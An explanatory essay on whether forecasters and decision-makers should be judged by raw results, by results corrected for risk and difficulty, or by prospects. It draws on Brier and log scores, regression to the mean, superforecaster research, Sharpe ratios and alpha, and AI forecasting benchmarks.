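# Judging forecasters and decision-makers by results, by risk-adjusted results, or by prospects

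## Forecasts, decisions, results and luck

Anyone who makes forecasts or decisions under uncertainty builds up a track record, which is a list of past calls and how each one turned out. Fund managers, surgeons, weather forecasters, poker players and, more recently, AI systems that forecast or trade all have track records. Other people use these records to decide whom to hire, trust or pay. But chance affects every entry. A careful investor can lose money for years while a reckless one makes it, and nobody could tell from their raw results (the outcomes without any correction) which investor was the careful one.

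People disagree about whether to judge forecasters and decision-makers by results, risk-adjusted results, or prospects. Some would use results, such as the money made, the patients who lived, or the total score. Others would first adjust the results for risk and difficulty, so that a fund manager gets no credit for merely taking bigger risks and a surgeon isn't blamed for operating on sicker patients. A third group would look at a decision's prospects, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities given what anyone could know at the time, and disregard how it turned out.

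These views partly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that nine patients in ten survive, and the patient dies. Whether the decision was good depends on the odds and the alternatives at the time. One death is very little evidence of her skill, and her next two hundred operations will provide much more. Whether her hospital should reward surgeons by survival rates depends partly on which patients surgeons will turn away once they know the rule.

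### Three things to judge

A forecast is a stated probability, a decision is an action or bet based on it, and a result is what then happens. Any one of them can be good while the others are bad.

Ann buys a 40-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains the next day. The chance of rain is 60%, so her expected profit is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 20 dollars. It's a good bet, though it loses four times in ten. Ben buys the same kind of ticket when the chance of rain is 10%. His expected profit is 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 40 = −30 dollars, though he gains 60 dollars one time in ten. If Ann's day stays dry and Ben's turns wet, anyone who sees only the cash will rank Ben above Ann.

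Mark Otto, a retired US government statistician, names the four combinations of decision and outcome in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). A good decision with a good outcome is a "deserved win", and one with a bad outcome is a "bad beat". A bad decision that succeeds is "dumb luck", and one that fails is "just deserts". Otto worries most about dumb luck, because the reward arrives before anyone notices that the reasoning was poor. Rating Ben above Ann when the odds are clearly visible is what psychologists call outcome bias.

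The difference between a forecast and a decision is easier to miss. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and can bet on heads at even odds. If he stakes his whole bank on every toss, his chance of having any money left after ten tosses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, even though his forecast is exactly right. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out the stake that makes the bank grow fastest in the long run, called the Kelly fraction. For an even-odds bet with winning probability p, it is 2p − 1, here a fifth of the bank. A bad forecast can also lead to a good decision. If Ann had believed that the chance of rain was 95% rather than 60%, her forecast would have been badly off, but buying the ticket would still have been right.

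So profit is a poor measure of forecasting ability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, criticize tests that let AI systems trade on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if some event happens. They argue that trading profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. They cite an experiment in which six leading language models traded real money for 57 days. On one exchange, Kalshi, every model lost between 16% and 30.8%. On another, Polymarket, losses averaged 1.1%. A gap that wide probably has more to do with what the models traded, and how, than with how well they forecast. Their own benchmark therefore scores stated probabilities instead of bets.

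### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Some natural-looking rules reward lying. One such rule codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalizes the forecaster by the absolute difference between her stated probability and the outcome. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and states q, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. The penalty falls as q rises, so she does best by stating 100% even though she believes 70%.

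Squaring the gap fixes this, because her expected penalty is then lowest at q = 0.7, her real belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by stating something other than what she believes, and strictly proper if doing so would always give her a worse expected score.

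The squared gap is the Brier score, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau, where the scoring of forecasts had been a sore subject for more than fifty years. Forecasters were shading their forecasts to suit the scoring system, and Brier wanted a score that would give them no reason to. He worked it on ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, and somebody who simply said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale now common for yes-or-no questions, those figures halve to 0.095 and 0.21.)

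The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. The log score is also strictly proper, and differs from the Brier score mostly in how it treats small probabilities. If a disaster strikes after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who called the disaster impossible gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

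MacKay points out that a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is in just this position, so it is less excessive than it sounds. If a gambler bets the Kelly fraction against a bookmaker's odds, the expected gap between the gambler's and the bookmaker's log scores exactly equals the average growth rate of the gambler's bank. For the 60% coin at even odds, this is about 0.02, or 2% per toss.

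When there are more than two possible outcomes, the log score and the Brier score can disagree about which forecaster did better. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another had given 55%, 45% and 0. The second gets the better log score, having given the win a higher probability. The first gets a slightly better Brier score, because the Brier score also penalises concentrating the remaining probability on a single wrong outcome. Neither rule is the correct one, but the log score suits cases where the difference between unlikely and nearly impossible matters a lot.

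### How much of a score is chance

Suppose that an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and her Brier score is (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². Her expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Add and subtract p² on the right, and the expression separates into two parts:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls p(1 − p) the contribution from "irreducible randomness". It depends only on the event, so skill cannot lower it. The rest of the expected Brier score, (q − p)², is the forecaster's error. This error is zero only when the forecast q equals the true probability p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

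The error term is usually small next to the chance term. If the true probability of an event is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 90%, a serious misjudgement, has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Yet the overconfident forecaster gets the better score on seven such questions in ten. When the event happens, she scores 0.01 and the perfect forecaster scores 0.09. When it doesn't, she scores 0.81 and the perfect forecaster scores 0.49.

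An actual score also contains a luck term, (1 − 2q)(x − p), where x is the outcome. This term averages zero. It is always zero for anyone who always says 50%, since that forecaster scores 0.25 whatever happens, and it grows as forecasts move towards 0 or 1. Bold forecasters therefore have noisier records than timid ones, even if both are equally accurate. Luck matters less as questions accumulate, but it takes many questions to detect an error of ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to the expected score on each question.

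Nobody observes p, except for dice and coins, so we can't apply the formula to a single question about an election or a war. We can still use it to compare forecasters. If two forecasters answer the same questions, the irreducible part is identical for both and cancels when we subtract one score from the other, leaving the difference in their errors, plus luck. If they answer different questions, the irreducible part doesn't cancel. A perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.25 in a town where the chance of rain is 50% every day, and 0.09 in a desert where it is 10%. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover the same set of cases.

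A related split uses only observed frequencies. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the version that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, which separates calibration (whether events given 60% happen 60% of the time) from resolution (whether the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones). Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, has no resolution and scores 0.21. Another says 60% on 40 days, 24 of them wet, and 10% on the other 60 days, 6 of them wet. She is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.15, and the improvement of 0.06 comes from her resolution.

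### From a record to an estimate of skill

The same idea applies to whole records in any field. We can treat a record as skill plus luck, where skill is the part that would recur if the same person faced new cases of the same kind, and luck is the part we shouldn't expect to recur. Lane, in *Regression Toward the Mean*, illustrates this with a test made of six coin flips to call and six true-or-false questions about history. The average person gets three flips and four history questions right, for a total of 7. Someone who scores 10 probably knows some history and was probably also lucky with the coin. They will still know the history on a second test, but we shouldn't expect the same luck, so the best guess for their new score is between 7 and 10.

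Where exactly it lies depends on the reliability of the record, which is the share of the variation between people that comes from skill:

best estimate = group average + reliability × (record − group average).

Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, attributes these estimates to Truman Kelley, who worked on mental testing. The estimate equals a person's own record when reliability is 1, meaning luck played no part, and the group average when reliability is 0, meaning the records differ only by luck. We can estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results, provided both measurements are equally good and their luck is unrelated.

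*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between a forecaster's accuracy in one season of a forecasting tournament and in the next. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. If the reliability is 0.70 and the average Brier score is 0.20, a forecaster with a record of 0.12 is 0.08 better than average. We keep 70% of that difference, so we estimate her skill at 0.20 − 0.056 = 0.144. With a reliability of 0.2, the estimate would be 0.184, only slightly better than average.

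The 0.70 correlation may partly reflect steady habits of participation, because the season measure also takes account of how much each person took part. It also applies to whole seasons. For individual forecasts in the same study, the correlation between accuracy and past accuracy was only 0.13.

People who overlook regression to the mean invent other explanations for its effects. Lane retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a flight instructor who had noticed that cadets flew worse after praise and better after a reprimand. But the instructor was praising unusually good flying and reprimanding unusually bad flying, so the next attempt would tend to be closer to the cadet's average even if the instructor said nothing.

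Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the formula to predict the batting averages (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) of 18 baseball players. They started from each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and predicted his average for the rest of it. They estimated that only about 21% of the variation between players reflected skill, so they moved each record most of the way towards the group average. The adjusted estimates were more accurate than the raw averages for 15 of the 18 players and cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that equalises the luck across players.

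One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, who had started the season at .400. The formula predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as a hard case, because his earlier seasons already showed that he was exceptional and the calculation left them out. The estimate depends on the comparison group, and no formula determines which group is right. Brennan notes that in theory a person has as many of these estimates as groups they belong to. Comparing Clemente with 17 other hitters gives one estimate, and comparing him with batting champions would give another.

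If all the records are equally long and we treat them as a single group, the adjustment moves the estimates closer together without changing their ranking. If the records differ in length, it can change the ranking. Efron and Morris also looked at rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city at the top of the raw list had 29% more cases than expected, but that figure was very noisy, so the adjustment reduced the excess to 3.5%. The next city's raw excess of 21% was far more precise, and the adjustment reduced it only to 19%. In much the same way, the adjustment could rank a fund with fifteen good years above one with two brilliant years.

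## The case for judging people by their results

People who favor judging by results usually start by arguing that good results are much harder to invent afterwards than good reasons. A fund manager who has lost money can always say that her reasoning was sound and the market was irrational. Nobody can check this, because she is describing her reasoning after the event and has every motive to make it sound better. She can't explain away the loss itself, which is recorded in the accounts.

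*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two excuses forecasters make when an event they predicted hasn't happened: that it almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Either excuse is sometimes true, but a judge who always accepts them will never find a forecaster wrong, and so will never learn which forecasters to trust.

### What outsiders can't see

A second argument for judging people by their results is that outsiders rarely have all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and the outcome is a clue to what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a nurse leaves a bed rail down and the patient falls out. The fall is some evidence that the patient was confused or restless, which the nurse could have seen and we could not. Psychologists usually cite *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) for experiments in which people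 rated the same decision lower when it turned out badly, but Baron and Hershey call this a bias only when the judge already has all of that information.

Suppose a company's managers approve projects based on engineers' reports that shareholders never see. Half the managers read the reports carefully, and 10% of their projects fail. The other half skim them, and 30% of their projects fail. If each group approves 100 projects, there will be 40 failures, 30 of them from managers who skimmed. A shareholder who sees one project fail should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that its manager skimmed the report from 50% to 75%. A success should lower it only to 44%, because most projects succeed either way. Baron and Hershey remark that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well, and with numbers like these it makes sense for investigators to spend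 their time on failures.

Asking the managers wouldn't help much, since those who only skimmed the report would also say they had read it. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers want to deceive the people evaluating them. They think judging by outcomes is fairly harmless in ordinary life, but they worry about it when the judgment has serious consequences, as in malpractice suits and elections.

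We can also learn the odds for next time from outcomes. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about the share of red cards, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck, replacing the card each time, learns nothing because she already knew the share. A surgeon trying a new operation is like the person drawing from the unknown deck, and her early results should change what she does next even if every decision so far was reasonable.

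Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when judging by outcomes is justified, and criticized other research for failing to show that people who judge this way are making a mistake. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of arguing, for example, that because rain makes the grass wet and the grass is wet, it must have rained.

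A failure is evidence that a decision was bad, provided that bad decisions fail more often than good ones, but it isn't proof. How likely it is that the decision was bad also depends on how common bad decisions are. If only one manager in 100 skims the reports, a failure raises the chance that the manager skimmed them from 1% to about 3%. The shareholder should still conclude that the manager was probably careful and unlucky.

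### How far a record should move us

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is skilled after seeing their record equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times likelier a skilled person is to produce that record than an unskilled one.

Suppose 5% of fund managers are skilled and beat the market in 60% of years, while the other 95% beat it in 50% of years, and each year's result is independent of the others. The starting odds that a manager is skilled are 1 to 19. A winning year multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises the chance of skill from 5% to only 5.9%. Ten wins in ten years multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the chance to about 25%, so a manager with a perfect ten-year record is still probably unskilled. Among 100,000 such managers, about 30 skilled ones and 93 unskilled ones would have a perfect record.

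The same record means far more if skilled managers are much better than the rest:

| Skilled managers win in | Ten wins multiply the odds by | Chance of skill after ten wins | Chance of winning next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of years | 6.2 | 25% | 52% |
| 70% of years | 29 | 60% | 62% |
| 90% of years | 357 | 95% | 88% |

The last column matters most to an investor. Ten straight wins indicate a two-point improvement on a coin flip in the first row, but are close to proof of skill in the last.

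The share of skilled people matters too. If half of all managers were skilled enough to win 60% of the time, ten straight wins would raise the chance that a manager is skilled to 86%. So we can't judge how good a record is until we know how widely skill varies in the field. Someone can therefore trust results in chess and distrust them in stock-picking without being inconsistent.

Raw scores don't measure how widely skill varies, because some fields have easier questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that even the easiest sports question, whether the best team in the league will beat the worst, might be only 90-10, while the easiest geopolitical questions could be 99-1 or more. We need to know whether the same people keep beating others on the same questions.

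### Do good forecasting records last?

Until 2011, skeptics could plausibly argue that, at least in world politics, a correct forecast was mostly a fluke, in which events happened to match what the forecaster already believed. If so, one year's best forecasters should do no better than the others the next year.

A tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, was a good test. Five university-based groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers. IARPA also judged the groups by their results. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, it stopped funding all the other university groups after the second year.

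Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed 743 of the project's forecasters who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. IARPA, not the researchers, chose the 199 questions, but the forecasters chose which to answer and tried 121 on average. To stop people from looking good by picking easy questions, the researchers measured, in standard deviations, how each score compared with the other forecasters' scores on the same question.

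They then tested for consistency in two ways. First, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well a person's average on one set of questions would match their average on another set of the same kind and size. It was 0.88, and would have been near 0 if the scores were all luck. Second, once 25 questions had closed and forecasters had tried about 15 each, they picked out the best 100 and the worst 100. Over the remaining 174 questions, which took most of the two years, the two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart on average. This is a wide gap, since forecasters' overall averages had a standard deviation of only 0.29, and about 15 questions per forecaster had been enough to reveal it.

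Those comparisons were of groups, but Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* gives two figures for individuals, which the research group AI Impacts cites in its review of the project's evidence. The correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65. Each year the project named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year. If rankings were pure luck, only 2% would have.

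If only luck had changed between the two years, an alpha of 0.88 over both would imply a correlation of about 0.79 between them, a little higher than the observed 0.65. The two figures may not cover quite the same people, which could explain the gap. But the gap could also arise because some forecasters improved, lost interest or had less time to forecast.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) treats the two figures from the book as settling the question of luck, but cautions that "superforecasters" is the project's name for its top 2%, not a separate kind of person it discovered. There is no evidence of a gap in ability between the last person to make the cut and the first to miss it.

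### How much was the team?

The project assigned some volunteers at random to teams or to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and it put the superforecasters together in elite teams. If better working conditions last from one year to the next, better scores will too, so the persistence of those scores may not be due to the individual at all.

Teams and training can't explain most of the consistency among ordinary forecasters. Mellers and colleagues left the elite teams out of their main analysis, and found the same results when they put them back in. Being in an ordinary team had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, and training had one of 0.17. Squaring these correlations shows that teams can account for about 9% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and training for about 3%.

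The objection is much stronger against the superforecasters. When the project announced its plan for elite teams, some experts predicted that the lucky "supers" would soon fall back towards the average. Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters, as a group, showed no regression toward the mean from one year to the next. But they had also moved into elite teams in the meantime, which could have offset any regression, so the result doesn't prove that luck played no part in their selection.

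Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, measured how much moving to an elite team improved forecasters' accuracy. Forecasters who just made the cut had almost the same first-year scores as those who just missed it, so any jump in second-year accuracy at the cut-off should come from the invitation. The jump was 0.265 standard deviations per question (standard error 0.035), about half the gap between the best and worst 100 forecasters in the earlier comparison. This is probably an underestimate of the effect of joining a team, because some invited forecasters declined.

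By a rough calculation, a group chosen for its high scores should lose about 35% of its lead over the average in the following year, given a year-to-year correlation of 0.65. If forecasters' averages follow a bell curve, the top 2% start about 2.4 standard deviations ahead. At 0.29 per standard deviation, their lead is 0.70, and they should lose about 0.25 of it. The invitation improved their scores by 0.265, about enough to offset that loss. So the missing regression is about what we should expect from people who were partly lucky in their first year and then got better colleagues. The boost also helps explain why 70% of them kept their status. On these assumptions, only about a quarter would have stayed in the top 2% without it.

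The invitation brought talented teammates, training and a flattering title, and nobody knows which of these improved the superforecasters' performance. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well they would have done if nobody had called them super. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", which fits the numbers well.

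Self-selection is harder to measure. The volunteers all had degrees, scored well on reasoning tests, and stayed two years for a few hundred dollars that didn't depend on their accuracy. They also had an incentive to answer questions they thought they knew more about than others did. Scoring people against others on the same question removes the advantage of picking easy questions, but not the advantage of picking subjects you know well. Someone who forecasts only Greek debt, and does it very well, might be ordinary on assigned questions.

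Someone who favors judging people by results can accept nearly all of this. Diligence persists from year to year just as intelligence does, so it counts as part of a forecaster's skill. An employer who wants accurate forecasts needn't care whether diligence or intelligence produced the record. But she should care whether a team contributed to it, because a superforecaster who did well in a team won't forecast as well alone.

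### Pundits who don't keep score

If records are this informative, it's natural to demand them from everyone who makes public predictions. Most pundits have none. Tetlock and colleagues blame vague wording. A statement that something "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%, depending on the context, so it is compatible with any outcome. They want people on opposite sides of a debate to publicly state probabilities on the same questions and be scored on them. The losers would have to admit their mistakes or explain them away, and explaining them away would get harder with every round they lost.

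Some evidence suggests that pundits see the danger. In an earlier study, published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who struggled to outperform even simple statistical models. He had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

We also can't identify good forecasters by their credentials. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) distinguish experts, who can be identified from a résumé, from skilled forecasters, who can be identified only by tracking their accuracy. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 or 30 percent. The analysts had classified information and the project's volunteers did not. This result compares two whole systems, so it doesn't show that the typical volunteer was better than the typical analyst.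 But someone choosing between the two groups by job titles and security clearances would have picked the less accurate one.

Some people think the demand for forecasting scores is too narrow. They argue that a person who keeps making good decisions over decades must be implicitly forecasting well, because every long-term decision is a bet on the future. One success could be luck, but a long run of them is very unlikely to be. On this view, an entrepreneur with several successful companies already has a track record, and a better one than a hobbyist's average Brier score.

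I̶t is true that a run of successes is evidence of something.

But a run of successes is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because one success makes the next more likely. Suppose skilled founders succeed with their first company 20% of the time and unskilled founders 10%. A first success then doubles the odds that a founder is skilled. After that, both kinds of founder attract investors and good employees more easily, which raises their chances to 60% and 50%. Each later success therefore multiplies the odds of skill by only 1.2. Three successes in a row multiply them by about 2.9, compared with 8 if the founders' chances had stayed at 20% and 10%.

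The entrepreneur's record also reflects many abilities besides forecasting. He may be superb at hiring and raising money and still miss nearly every deadline he announces. Whether he met his past deadlines is a much better guide than his wealth to whether he will meet the next one. And when nobody scores his forecasts, there is no fixed list of which ones count, so his admirers and critics can each pick the ones that support their view.

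The scored record is also narrow. IARPA's questions stayed open for 109 days on average and had clear answers, and forecasters didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking. Tetlock and colleagues warn against assuming that the winners of such tournaments will also contribute the most to scientific knowledge. The record used to judge someone should therefore match the job. A bank that wants probabilities should look at scored probabilities. An investor choosing a founder should look mainly at the companies that person has built, allowing for how much the first success helped the later ones.

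### Holding people answerable

Sometimes we judge people by results without meaning to rate their judgment. In a 1966 study by the psychologist Elaine Walster, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Baron and Hershey don't count this as outcome bias, because "responsible" may refer to how much blame or punishment the driver deserves. They think it generally makes sense to punish worse consequences more severely, because we seldom know what the person knew, serious harm is a clue to serious negligence, and a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others.

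The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, but if no child appears, he has only a little carelessness to regret. His decision about the brakes was equally poor in both cases, so someone rating his judgment should give it the same mark. Whether he deserves more blame if the child dies is a separate question, which Nagel and the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed in a pair of 1976 papers, both called "Moral Luck".

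## The case for correcting results for risk and difficulty

A fund manager who borrows money to buy more of an index fund, which holds the whole market, will beat most of her colleagues whenever the market does well. A forecaster who answers only easy questions will have an excellent Brier score. Neither has shown any skill. People who favor correcting results agree that outcomes are the right evidence, but would first subtract the result anyone could have gotten by taking the same risk or answering the same questions.

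Investors have a practical reason to correct a manager's returns for risk. Index funds charge very little, so an investor shouldn't pay a manager's much larger fee for returns that an index fund would have given her.

### Correcting returns for risk

The economist William Sharpe proposed the best-known correction in 1966. The Sharpe ratio compares what an investor earned above a safe asset, such as short-term government debt, with how much those earnings bounced around:

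Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of the excess return.

An investor who borrows at the risk-free rate to double her holding doubles both her average excess return and its standard deviation, so her Sharpe ratio stays the same. According to CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, Sharpe designed the ratio to divide expected return by expected volatility, but he had no satisfactory way of predicting either, so he used past returns. Most people who quote the ratio now do the same, though it can take decades of returns to tell whether a good ratio is due to luck.

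Alpha is the part of a return that the portfolio's exposure to the market doesn't explain. Jensen (1968) introduced it in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964* to measure how well fund managers predict prices. McGraw Hill's *Measuring fund performance* gives the usual formula, which an analyst fits to a fund's past returns:

fund return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate).

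Beta is the fund's exposure to the market. If beta is 2, the fund's excess return tends to rise or fall by two percentage points when the market's excess return rises or falls by one. Jensen applied the formula to 115 mutual funds and found that, on average, they did no better than buying and holding the market.

Suppose safe assets pay 3% a year and the market returns 9% on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. Carla borrows a dollar at 3% for every dollar her clients give her and puts both into an index fund, so she averages 2 × 9 − 3 = 15%. Daniel picks stocks and keeps much of his clients' money in cash. His beta is 0.5, and he averages 8%.

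| | Carla | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 15% | 8% |
| Beta | 2 | 0.5 |
| Return from market exposure alone | 3 + 2 × 6 = 15% | 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6% |
| Alpha | 0% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 30% | 8.5% |
| Sharpe ratio | 12/30 = 0.40 | 5/8.5 = 0.59 |

Carla's clients earned almost twice as much as Daniel's, but they could have earned that themselves by borrowing to invest in an index fund. An investor willing to take Carla's level of risk would have done better to borrow and buy more of Daniel's fund. That investment would have averaged 20.6% with enough borrowing to raise its standard deviation to 30%. In a year when the market fell by 20%, Carla would lose 43%, while Daniel would lose 6.5% if he earned his usual alpha.

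The Sharpe ratio and alpha can disagree, because the Sharpe ratio adjusts for all of a fund's volatility, while alpha adjusts only for the part shared with the market. If Daniel owned only a handful of stocks, his standard deviation might be 21.4% instead of 8.5%. His alpha would still be 2%, but his Sharpe ratio would drop to 0.23, well below the index fund's 0.40. That should worry an investor with all her savings in Daniel's fund, but an investor with 5% of her savings in it should care more about the alpha, since most of the extra volatility would average out across her portfolio.

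### Which risks to subtract

Jensen adjusted for only one risk, exposure to the market as a whole. Economists have since found other features of stocks associated with higher average returns over long periods, such as small company size or a low price relative to assets. Many now also subtract the returns a fund would have earned from its exposure to these "factors".

QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarizes a study by Steven Edwards that shows how much depends on the list. Edwards used the language model GPT-4o to simulate 100 investors with different philosophies, such as value investors, contrarians and investors who chase rising prices. Each picked 50 US stocks. He combined the 50 most popular picks into a portfolio and calculated its returns over 561 trading days from January 2024. The model's training data ended before then, so it couldn't have included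 those returns.

When Edwards weighted the stocks by company size, the portfolio returned 29.5% a year, against 15.3% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies. He subtracted the return explained by the portfolio's exposure to six factors: the market, company size, cheapness, profitability, how fast companies invest, and recent price rises. That left an alpha, or unexplained return, of about 10% a year. If the true alpha were zero, the chance of an estimate this far from zero would be only about 1 in 1,000.

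Edwards thinks this alpha, which looks like strong evidence of skill, most likely came from a heavy bet on large technology companies when investors were marking up anything related to AI. His six factors did not include one for that bet. The significance test couldn't detect this omission, because it tests whether the remaining return is too large to be chance, and a missing risk can produce a large and steady return for as long as the boom lasts. Edwards also says that one market cycle isn't enough to settle whether the model had useful information about the stocks. QuantPedia's commentary is more confident that the model had none.

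Correcting for risk can also go too far. Any set of winning stocks has something in common, so a judge who looks for a common factor after seeing the returns can always redescribe the investor's skill as exposure to that factor. An investor who bought technology companies in January 2024 because she had worked out that the AI boom would continue would have shown excellent judgment, but correcting for a technology factor would remove most of her credit for it. It seems fairest to choose the factors before seeing the returns, and to include only those that the investor's clients could have bought exposure to cheaply without her help.

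Edwards also ran a comparison that doesn't depend on a theory of risk. He asked the same model for stocks with one neutral prompt and no invented investors, and 92% of the stocks matched the portfolio chosen by the 100 invented investors. The invented investors therefore had little effect on the returns. Edwards concludes that the model mostly named the companies that the media talk about most.

### Correcting forecasts for difficulty

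Forecasters can improve their averages by choosing easy questions. Suppose the true chance of the event is 10% on every easy question and 40% on every hard one. Even a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, has an expected Brier score of 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones. Eve is perfect and answers mostly hard questions, while Frank answers mostly easy ones and is always ten percentage points off, which adds 0.01 to his expected score.

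| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0.09 on 20 questions | 0.24 on 80 questions | 0.21 |
| Frank | 0.10 on 80 questions | 0.25 on 20 questions | 0.13 |

Frank is worse than Eve on both kinds of question, yet his average is much better. This could happen without any cheating if he likes forecasting elections in countries where the incumbent always wins. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) raises this problem about a platform whose users choose their own questions, and does not rank those users by their raw scores.

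The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variation in AI forecasting systems' performance to the difficulty of the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and found that the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores and the model for only 0.5%. The models were probably similar in ability, and the 85.2% includes unexpected outcomes that every model forecast badly. Still, with proportions like these, a forecaster given slightly easier questions could easily score better than a more skilled one.

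One way to correct for difficulty is a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a simple baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

The forecaster from the first section scored 0.15 in a place where it rained on 30% of days. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.21, so her skill score is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 29%. If the baseline is the local frequency of rain, a forecaster no longer gains an advantage by working in a desert. A skill score of zero doesn't prove incompetence, because even a perfect forecaster can't beat the baseline if the chance of rain is the same every day.

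A second method is to compare people with others who answered the same question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score on each question, so a negative result means better than average. Mellers and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation, which stops a few questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the average. Neither step accounts for questions getting easier with time. The winner of an election, for example, is much clearer the night before than six months ahead. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* therefore compares each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts other people made just before it.

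Such peer scores depend on who the peers are, so the same forecasts can earn a high score among beginners and a mediocre one among experts. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran into a related problem in 2024, when it compared AI bots with each other and with a group of paid professionals. One bot ranked 40th on the leaderboard for bots but first on the leaderboard that compared each bot with the professionals, partly because of one question about whether the song "Rockstar" would win an award. The bot's forecast was 1%, the median bot's was 62%, and the song won. Metaculus bases its peer scores on log scores, so the bot lost 383 points on this question alone. The professionals hadn't answered it, so it didn't count in the comparison with them.

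Metaculus also had to decide how much weight to give questions with related outcomes. If mpox spreads, it will probably reach many countries, so we learn less about a forecaster from fifteen questions about fifteen countries than from fifteen unrelated ones. For a group of N logically linked questions, Metaculus proposed giving each a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three questions on whether growth will exceed 0%, 1% and 2% would each get a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. This rule is sensible, but it can't be derived from first principles. Adopting weights moved one bot from 18th place to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

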